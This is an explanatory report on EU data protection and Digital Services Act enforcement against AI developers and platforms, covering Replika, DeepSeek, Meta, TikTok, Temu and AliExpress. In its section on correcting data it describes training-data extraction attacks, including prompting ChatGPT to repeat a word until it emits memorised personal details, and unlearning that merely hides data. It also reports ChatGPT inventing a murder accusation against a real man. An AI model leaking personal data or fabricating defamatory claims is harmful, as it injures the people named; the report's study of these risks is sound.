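Replika is an app that offers users a "virtual friend" to talk to. In February 2023, the Garante ordered the app to suspend its service in Italy because of risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante later fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for having no legal basis for using personal data and no age checks at the time, and ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR. It left the legal basis for the underlying AI system, from training onwards, to a separate investigation (EDPB's *AI*).

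The Garante moved much faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In late January 2025, it asked the two companies behind it what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China (Garante, *IA*, 2025). The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them (Garante, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 30 January, the Garante banned them from processing the data of people in Italy (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

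By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, but people could still reach the website, as Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* notes. The ban, which covers the companies' service but not the open-weight model behind it, was still in force in March 2026. In June 2025, Berlin's authority instead used Article 16 of the DSA to report the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

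Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 after pressure from the Irish authority. During the pause, Meta improved its notices and objection forms, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. It announced that training would start on 27 May 2025. The Irish authority has also investigated X over its chatbot Grok.

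A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the higher regional court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards and to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

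Sensitive data were the hardest part of the case. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have made public about themselves, which may include a post about their own illness but not a post about a friend's. The Cologne court held that, for third parties such as the friend, the prohibition takes effect only when they ask Meta to remove the data. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice, also about Meta, which held that if a company collects a set of data as a block, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The Cologne ruling is weak authority on this point because it followed only a summary examination.

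### Correcting and erasing data in a model

People can require a company to correct false data about them (GDPR Article 16) and, in certain circumstances, to erase their data (Article 17). An employee can find and change a person's record in a database, but a language model has no separate record for each person. Training adjusts billions of parameters slightly for each piece of text, and the model uses the same parameters for many unrelated subjects.

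Even so, models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, some containing real people's contact details. Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) by asking it to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and began to produce training text. About 17 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

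A model is much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) estimated that models generate a passage that appears ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book but little of most other books. Someone whose name appears on a single web page is therefore at lower risk than a celebrity, though Carlini and colleagues recovered text that came from only one document.

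False statements are harder to trace because the training data may contain nothing false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A birthday cannot be inferred from other facts about a person, so a model that has rarely or never seen it can only guess. The usual tests of language models reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

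In 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, only block information about the person. A 2025 complaint in Norway concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. After an update, ChatGPT searched the web for him and stopped repeating the story, but noyb pointed out that the false information might still be in the model.

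OpenAI argued in the Italian case that it warns users about errors. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had accepted in 2024 that such warnings are useful, but it did not accept that they release a company from the duty of accuracy.

| Method | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks answers that contain a certain name or detail | The data stay in the model, and people who download the model can run it without the filter |
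| Further training | Trains the model to give a different answer or none | The old information is often recoverable |
| Retraining | Removes the data and trains a new model from the start | It is very expensive, and the new model can still invent false statements |

OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects errors by further training where it can, and otherwise keeps the person's information out of the answers. Such filters can be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. This also kept other people with the same names out of ChatGPT's answers.

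"Unlearning" methods use further training to make a model forget something without retraining it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). With methods designed to keep the model useful, the model retained about 21 percent of the knowledge it was meant to forget. This rose to 83 percent when the researchers compressed the model by storing its parameters less precisely, as many people do to run models on cheaper computers. The methods had largely hidden the information instead of removing it. Later methods may do better, but an authority should test a model after compression and further training before accepting that the data are gone.

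For most individual complaints, an authority could reasonably order the company to apply a precise filter now and remove the data before training its next model. Companies replace their models often, so this would cost far less than retraining an existing one for each request. It would still fall short of the erasure Article 17 requires, because the old model would contain the data for as long as anyone used it.

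### What the data omnibus would change

In the data omnibus, the Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI unless another law requires consent. The balancing test would still apply. Companies would also have to limit the data they use, give people more information and let anyone object without giving a reason. Today, people who object must normally explain their particular situation.

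The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite the company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's output. A separate change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data would not be personal for a company that cannot identify anyone from them, even if another company could.

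In its mandate of October 2026, the Council rejected the new definition. White reports that it kept an exception for sensitive data in AI training, added safeguards, and clarified the legal basis for training. Companies could train on personal data if they had a legitimate interest under Article 6, and people would have a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, though Germany's reported objections were mainly about cookies and the lack of an impact study. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027.

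Supporters argue that clear rules would cut costs and encourage innovation. They have a good point about sensitive data. Nobody can remove every remark about health or religion from billions of web pages, so a strict reading of Article 9 of the GDPR would make almost all web-scale training unlawful. Authorities could not enforce that reading consistently, so it would do little to protect people.

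Opponents object that companies would gain access to what people, including those who have never used their products, wrote years ago for other purposes. noyb's *KI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation". It criticises a leaked draft from September, which noyb read as normally putting the interests of AI companies first. noyb also published a German request to restrict people's rights to information, correction and erasure. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, raised a different objection, arguing that the Commission's original proposals would create more problems than they solved.

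The mandate as Rudl describes it would change fairly little on legitimate interests, because the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept them as a possible basis for training. Its exception for sensitive data would change much more. At present, an authority can challenge a web-scale dataset because it contains such data without a valid exception. Under the new rule, the authority would have to show that the company had not tried hard enough to keep the data out, which would take more technical work and leave more room for argument.

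### What a model can do

These powers concern only the handling of personal data. A developer could satisfy the authority by removing every name from its training data without making the model any less able to break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon.

Opinion 28/2024 gives authorities one narrow way to consider misuse. When they weigh a company's legitimate interests, they may consider whether it has taken steps to limit harmful uses such as deepfakes, phishing, disinformation and manipulative AI agents. A developer with no safeguards might fail this balancing test partly for that reason. But the test protects the people whose data the company processes, so it is poorly suited to dangers to everyone else, such as an attack on a power grid. If the model is anonymous and its users enter no personal data, the test does not apply to its use.

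An authority could still keep a dangerous model off the market temporarily by banning the data processing behind it. It would have to justify the ban by how the company had handled personal data, and lift it once the company had fixed the problem, even if the model was still dangerous.

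## Making a platform explain its recommendations

A single recommendation rarely counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, so people who want to know why a post appeared in their feed have to rely mainly on the DSA.

### The duties in Articles 25, 27 and 38

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to all online platforms except micro and small enterprises. Their terms and conditions must set out, in plain language, the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. A parameter here is a criterion, such as how long someone watched similar videos, not a number inside a trained model. Platforms must state at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). They do not have to list every criterion, according to the law firm Freshfields.

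If a platform offers several ways of ranking, Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users switch between them at any time. Users must be able to reach the control "directly and easily" from the part of the service where the ranking takes place, so a setting deep in a privacy menu would probably not be enough.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large services to offer an option without profiling for each recommender system, so a social network that uses separate systems to rank its home page, short videos and comments needs three such options. The option does not have to be the default or chronological. TikTok's version, introduced in 2023, replaced personal recommendations with videos popular in the user's area and around the world.

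Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. Lawyers often call such designs dark patterns. The article does not apply to practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law covers, so the data protection authority normally handles a misleading consent box for personal data.

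### What users can learn from TikTok's page

TikTok's help page *How TikTok recommends content* divides the factors behind its main feed into three groups:

- the user's interactions, such as the videos they like, share, comment on, watch in full or skip
- the content, such as its sounds, hashtags, number of views and country of publication
- the user's details, such as language, location, time zone and type of device.

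TikTok adds that interactions, including viewing time, generally count for more than the rest.

Suppose a woman watches three dieting videos to the end, and her feed then fills with more of them. She can learn from the page that watching counts even if she never pressed "like", and that skipping such videos may help. But the page doesn't explain how much one skipped video offsets one she watched, or why the system treated a cooking video as part of the same subject. TikTok's remark about interactions gives her a rough order of importance, but Article 27 also requires TikTok to give the reasons for that order.

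*Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) repeats a criticism by several legal scholars that a few vague sentences about main parameters hardly amount to transparency. TikTok's list is more useful because a user can act on some of it, but it describes the system in general, and the user wants to know about her own feed.

TikTok has also attached reasons to individual videos, and some of these were wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed them. A wrong reason can be worse than a vague one, because the user may change the wrong habit.

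### AliExpress and the case for publishing weights

Part of the Commission's case against AliExpress concerned the transparency of its recommender systems, and that part ended in June 2025 without a finding of a breach. The binding commitments described in the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) require the marketplace to let people choose how far each recommender system personalises its suggestions, whether or not they have an account. AliExpress must also explain in plain language how it recommends products, including on the search results page, where shoppers are more likely to see the explanation than in the terms and conditions.

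The commitments last five years, and breaking one is automatically a breach of the DSA. An independent trustee reports to the Commission on how AliExpress carries them out. (The fine that Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 was for poor control of the risks from illegal products.)

*Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act* (Chapman, 2025) considers the wording too loose. The trustee has no way to measure a "user-friendly option" to "exercise options", and AliExpress can describe its ranking without disclosing the data it uses or the weight it gives each factor.

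Knowing the weights can help people understand a platform's recommendations, as Twitter, now X, showed in 2023 when it published much of its ranking code. Its system predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a report to the moderators −369.

If a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, the photograph scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. If the same user has a 4 percent chance of liking a provocative political post, a 5 percent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 − 0.001 × 369 = 0.326. The post ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph.

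A sentence such as "we consider likes and replies" would leave out that one reply counted as much as 27 likes. But the weights did not show how the system arrived at the 5 percent, and a company can change them overnight. Chapman's demand makes the most sense for researchers and regulators, who can follow changes over time. Most users would probably get more from a plain statement that posts likely to start an argument rank higher.

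### When a platform demotes a post

A post may also rank low because the platform has demoted it for breaking the rules. The DSA then requires more than a general description:

- Under Article 14, the terms and conditions must explain how the service moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review.
- Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or demotes a post as illegal or against its terms must give the user a specific statement of reasons, including whether it detected the post or made the decision automatically.
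- Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints, and a platform may not decide them solely by automated means.

In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act when it restricted the visibility of Dutch privacy researcher Danny Mekić's account without properly telling him why.

These duties do not cover ordinary ranking, where a post ranks low only because the system predicted little interest in it. Users cannot distinguish this from demotion, so a user who receives no statement of reasons cannot tell whether the platform broke the rule or never demoted the post.

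### The Amsterdam case against Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 over the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. It had already complained to the Irish regulator in April (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*), but wanted an urgent ruling before the Dutch elections on 29 October. Bits of Freedom (2025) argued that Meta had hidden the non-profiled feed behind a logo and that users who found it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section.

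On 2 October, the district court found a breach of Articles 27(3) and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that the court did not accept that people who move between sections deliberately give up the feed they chose. The court held that making them choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and also breaches Article 25. *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (DLA Piper, 2025) therefore classifies a setting that does not last as a dark pattern.

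The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and the control easy to reach in several parts of both apps. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million. Meta answered that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should apply only until the elections. The appeal court then suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the elections took place under the old design.

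Meta made the changes for Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though technical problems delayed them for roughly 4 percent of users. Fabbri infers from Meta's two arguments that the company never meant to comply. That is too harsh, since litigants often argue in the alternative and the appeal court agreed that two weeks was unrealistic, although Meta's own estimate also proved far too long.

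In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Under the old limit, Meta would have faced no further penalties after ignoring the order for 50 days.

The appeal judgment has limited authority on the DSA because Meta withdrew its objections to the finding of a breach shortly before the hearing, saying it would contest that finding in full proceedings. The judges therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. They did decide one design point in Meta's favour, ruling that a small downward arrow beside "For you" is a clear enough sign of a menu.

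Neither court ruled on the missing features, because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order about them. A company could therefore make the choice of feed permanent but still discourage people from choosing the alternative by making it inconvenient to use. Article 25 may well prohibit this, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in July 2026. If Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version used in the rest of the EU. Meta also maintains that such questions are for the Commission and European regulators to decide, not national courts. Fabbri rejects this on legal grounds but notes that the Commission had issued no guidance on what the control should look like.

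### Whether the options work and whether anyone uses them

Solarova and colleagues examined how outside auditors had checked Articles 27(3) and 38 in the first yearly audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors used different tests for the same duties:

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Changing the options changed the recommendations |
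| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The control was available and easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | Too little evidence that the options had worked throughout the period |

About a year later, the Amsterdam court provisionally found that the controls on several parts of Facebook and Instagram were not easy to reach. Meta may have changed its design since the audit. Still, the auditors had largely confirmed that a control existed, while the court examined what happened to a user's choice after the user closed the app.

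None of the tests showed whether the alternative feeds were free of profiling. A platform could stop using someone's viewing history but still infer their interests from their location and device. An auditor could test for profiling by creating two accounts with very different histories, switching both to the non-profiled option and comparing the results. If the feeds differ in ways that match the histories, the platform is probably still profiling.

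Figures on how many people use the option are harder to find. In August 2025, the Commission advertised a contract for research partly on how often users switch to it, which suggests that the Commission lacked good figures of its own.

An American experiment gives some idea of how a chronological feed affects users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. More than 20,000 people took part on each service. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

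Bagchi and colleagues later noted in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024) that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking of news during the experiment, which may have made the normal feed look better than usual. That change is less likely to have affected the result on time spent, which helps explain why a company that earns money from advertising would not make a feed without profiling easy to find. The result on untrustworthy sources gives reason not to assume that such a feed is safer.

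### Applying the rules to ChatGPT

Articles 25 and 27 apply to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI therefore probably has no duty under Article 27 to publish the main parameters of ChatGPT's answers. Freshfields takes the same view of search engines in general. The searchable catalogue of custom GPTs may be an exception, if it is an online platform.

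Search engines do have a similar duty under a 2019 EU regulation protecting businesses that depend on online platforms and search engines. They must publish the main parameters of their ranking and the relative importance of each. But the Commission proposed repealing that regulation in its data omnibus. If lawmakers agree without extending Article 27 to them, search engines will lose their clearest duty to explain ranking to the public just as chatbots take over part of their work.

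Article 38 is harder to interpret because it expressly covers very large search engines "that use recommender systems", but Article 3(s) defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". Read literally, the definition excludes systems used by search engines, so Article 38's reference to search engines has no effect. Recital 75 gives this reading some support, since it applies the special duties to search engines only "to the extent they are applicable".

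A court would probably reject the literal reading, because EU courts avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. Articles 34 and 40 also refer to the recommender systems of search engines, and the definition includes the ranking of search results. Search engines can also rank pages without profiling.

If Article 38 applies, OpenAI must offer a version of ChatGPT's search that does not profile the user. It could start by letting people switch off the use of saved memories and earlier conversations. The current conversation is harder. Someone who writes "I have diabetes, find me a breakfast recipe" wants the model to use that fact, much as with an ordinary search query. But the model is profiling if it infers that a user is about 14 from their spelling and worries, and chooses sources accordingly. Switching off that inference could also remove a protection for children.

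The meaning of "main parameters" matters for a chatbot even if Article 27 does not apply, because the Commission can demand an explanation of ChatGPT's algorithms under Article 40(3). If a user asks which heater to buy for a small flat, the answer depends on several steps, and OpenAI could explain some of them much better than others.

| Step | What happens | What the company could explain |
|---|---|---|
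| Searching | The model writes its own search queries, perhaps adding the user's city | When it searches and which personal details it adds |
| Ranking | A search system returns 30 pages in order | The main criteria, as for any search engine |
| Selecting | The model relies on four of the pages | Any rules that favour or exclude certain sources |
| Wording | The model names one heater first and mentions another's faults | Its instructions to the model, the aims of training and the results of tests |

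No complete list of criteria exists for the last two steps that the company could copy into its terms and conditions. Publishing the model's billions of parameters would not help a user understand a recommendation, and an explanation generated by the model may be wrong.

Experiments can still show what influences the answer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that contradicted each other. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored signs of quality that matter to people, such as scientific references. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. Newer models may behave differently, but a company can run the same tests on its own models.

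For a chatbot, the main parameters could therefore be the factors that most often change the answer when the company varies them. OpenAI could ask 200 shopping questions, shuffle the order of the retrieved pages each time, and count how often the first recommendation changes. It would also have to repeat each question without shuffling, because the model's answers can vary even when the pages stay in the same order. If the recommendation changed in 70 cases with shuffling and 10 without, the order of the pages would be a main parameter. The result would hold only for that version of the model and that kind of question, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test after each major update.

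## Making a company assess the risks of its algorithms

A company can describe its ranking accurately without checking whether it harms anyone. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the owners of very large platforms and search engines to check for such harm and reduce the risks they find.

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The company must first identify the systemic risks of its service in the EU. It has to cover at least the four groups of risks in Article 34(1), which range from illegal content to harm to people's well-being. For every group except illegal content, it must look for "actual or foreseeable" effects, so it cannot wait for proof that harm has occurred.

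The groups are broad enough to cover harms that the article does not name, such as addiction. *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, an analysis by the law firm Schjødt, links addiction to two of the four groups. Recitals 81 and 83 support this link by mentioning interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour.

For each risk, the company must examine whether and how five factors influence it:

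- the design of its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system"
- its content moderation
- its terms and conditions, and how it enforces them
- the systems that select and show advertisements
- its data practices.

The words "any other relevant algorithmic system" extend the duty beyond feeds. On a social network, they could cover software that estimates users' ages, suggestions in the search box or a built-in chatbot. A company's data practices matter if, for example, it infers from people's viewing that they are depressed and uses that to choose their next video. The company also has to consider differences between regions and languages, and deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts.

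The company must then consider how severe and how likely each risk is. Recital 79 suggests asking how many people a harm could affect and whether anyone could reverse it.

The first assessment is due when the strict duties begin, and the company must repeat it at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before it launches any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain called TikTok Lite, which rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU, so the Commission never had to decide whether the launch broke the law or what "critical" means.

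Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the specific risks the company has identified. It lists eleven kinds of measures, including changing the interface, testing and adapting algorithms, hiring more staff and marking deepfakes, but the company chooses which to use. A reminder that everyone dismisses, for example, is not effective. A ban on all videos about food would stop a feed from filling with dieting clips, but it would also remove every recipe, so it would hardly be proportionate. The company must pay particular attention to how its measures affect fundamental rights.

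The company sends its report to the Commission and later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. These documents matter because a published report may contain little more than the company's conclusions.

### How a company scores a risk

The DSA does not prescribe a method for assessing risk. A common one is to score the severity and likelihood of a harm, multiply the two to get the "inherent" risk, and then lower that figure to account for the company's safeguards, which gives the "residual" risk. The residual risk usually determines whether the company thinks it needs to do more.

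Suppose a company that owns a video app assesses the risk that teenagers will see long runs of extreme dieting videos. It scores severity at 5 out of 5 and likelihood at 4 out of 5, so the inherent risk is 5 × 4 = 20. On its scale, a score up to 5 is low, 6 to 12 is medium and anything higher is high. Its engineers believe that their safeguards, mainly software that breaks up runs of similar videos, remove 80 percent of the risk. The residual risk is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4, or "low".

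That label depends on the estimate that the software removes 80 percent of the risk. Suppose the engineers tested it only on videos in English, which make up a quarter of what European teenagers watch on the app, and that it removes only 20 percent of the risk in other languages. Overall, it then removes 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35 percent of the risk, and the residual risk is 20 × 0.65 = 13, or "high". A regulator who checked only the scores for severity and likelihood would have found nothing wrong, because both were correct.

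Likelihood can mislead too, because it may mean the chance of harm to one user or to anyone on the service. A company could fairly call a harm rare if it affects one teenager in 10,000 each month, but on a service with 10 million teenage users, that is 1,000 teenagers a month. Multiplying severity by likelihood can also hide how severe a harm is. A harm with severity 5 and likelihood 1 gets the same score as one with severity 1 and likelihood 5, although the first might be a death and the second a minor annoyance.

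TikTok rates risks in words instead of numbers. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 report, which gives a single set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks". The category includes spending too long on the app, seeing many similar videos, comparing oneself with others and copying dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the category's severity medium-high and its probability "likely", which gave an inherent risk of medium-high and a residual risk of medium. These ratings do not show how TikTok rated repeated exposure to similar videos, or whether it considered the risk greater for minors than for adults.

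The evidence for the lower residual rating is also weak. Isola points out that TikTok relied partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, applies to videos that its rules allow. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show someone fifty permitted ones about the same sad subject.

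### The fines on Temu and AliExpress

The Commission has fined two marketplaces under these articles. Its other findings in the table are only preliminary.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| May | Temu | Assessment of the risk from illegal products | Non-compliance decision, €200 million fine |
| July | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
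| July | AliExpress | Assessment and reduction of the risk from illegal products | Non-compliance decision, €550 million fine |
| November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in its main feed | Preliminary findings |
| November | Temu | Measures against illegal products | Preliminary findings |
| December | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

The European Commission fined Temu only for assessing its risks poorly. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own marketplace. Temu seriously underestimated how often shoppers were likely to come across illegal items, and it failed to properly examine how its recommender systems and the influencers who promote its products could help such items spread.

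The Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Chargers and toys are not typical of everything Temu sells, so these results do not show what share of its products is illegal, but the case did not depend on that figure. Temu could have bought and tested products itself, which would have made its risk assessment specific to Temu.

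Temu said that it disagreed with the decision and was considering its options (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). It had until 28 August to submit an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October. The plan only had to fix the risk assessment, which does not in itself take dangerous chargers off the market.

On 17 November, the Commission therefore issued new preliminary findings on Temu's safeguards. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports the Commission's provisional view that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it receives. The Commission also provisionally found that Temu classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but does not give them priority for physical checks,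 and that traders can carry on selling through another store if Temu closes one.

The AliExpress decision of 20 July covered both the assessment and the safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) explains that the company overestimated how well its system detected illegal products and underestimated its moderators' workload. The first mistake leads to the second, because moderators have to find what the system misses. Suppose sellers upload 100,000 illegal listings a month and the company expects its software to catch 95 percent of them, leaving 5,000 for the moderators. If the software catches only 80 percent, it leaves 20,000, and a team sized for 5,000 will miss most of them.

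AliExpress had also failed to properly assess how its recommendations and advertising made the problem worse. The Commission ran its own tests and found that AliExpress recommended many illegal products, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures*. Some traders avoided product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, where requirements were looser. AliExpress also did not consistently apply its own penalties to traders who broke the rules.

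AliExpress plans to appeal, DW reports. The company considers the fine disproportionate and argues that the Commission ignored its improvements and voluntary commitments. This argument is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether there was a breach, because the Commission found that the breach lasted at least until June 2025, when the commitments became binding. The Commission had already reduced the fine somewhat because the DSA was new. AliExpress had to submit an action plan by 20 October. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of the national coordinators, then has a month to give an opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide, so a decision is due by about 20 December.

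### The preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

Illegal goods are fairly easy to assess because a laboratory can test a product such as a charger. But the Commission's cases against TikTok concern the design of the service and videos that are mostly legal.

In February, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These figures come from TikTok's own service, so it would have needed little or no new research to consider them.

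The Commission also doubted that TikTok's safeguards worked, because users could easily dismiss the screen time reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. According to The Journal, TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means.

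The findings of 6 November are about the feed showing users more and more of whatever they have watched or liked. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how this can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), citing Commission officials, reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately studied only videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. The officials were worried about users seeing hundreds or thousands of "what I eat in a day" videos in a row, although a single one may be harmless.

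The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. One official told reporters that the investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm. To judge whether a feed is harmful, a regulator mainly needs to know what it shows people and for how long, which the source code alone would not reveal.

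TikTok mentioned some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission considers that it did not analyse them properly or take effective measures. The officials told reporters that dispersion does not work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop relying on viewing time, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

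Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right about the safeguards because the Commission has not published the evidence and keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. TikTok can see most of the file and may find faults in it.

The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta on 3 December concern advertising. Its investigation found millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which people in the EU had seen billions of times. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not studying the scammers' usual tactics closely enough, such as using AI to make a fake video of a public figure who seems to have grown rich from an investment.

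Meta identified the risk of scams in its first four annual assessments, but the Commission considers that the risk remained largely unchanged over that period. A company can therefore assess its risks every year, as Article 34 requires, and still make little progress in reducing them. The Commission wants Meta to verify who its advertisers are, detect fake accounts, make it easier to report many advertisements at once, and share warnings with banks.

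Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said that in the past year it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts connected with scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Like TikTok's removal figures, these totals don't show what share of the scams Meta caught. 159 million advertisements would be nearly all of them if scammers submitted 160 million, but only about a third if they submitted 500 million. To measure its success, Meta would have to take a random sample of the advertisements people saw and count the scams among them.

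### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

Most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk reports, but in their 2026 reports they discussed generative AI in connection with nearly every kind of harm, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Scott and Jahangir searched the new reports with an AI tool that matches exact words, so they may have missed passages that use different terms. Some of the 2026 reports had not yet come out.

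Many of the examples concern AI content that users bring to the service from elsewhere. AliExpress reported generative AI had made it harder to tell fake reviews from real ones. TikTok said the technology made illegal content easier to create. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it wrote mostly about images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok.

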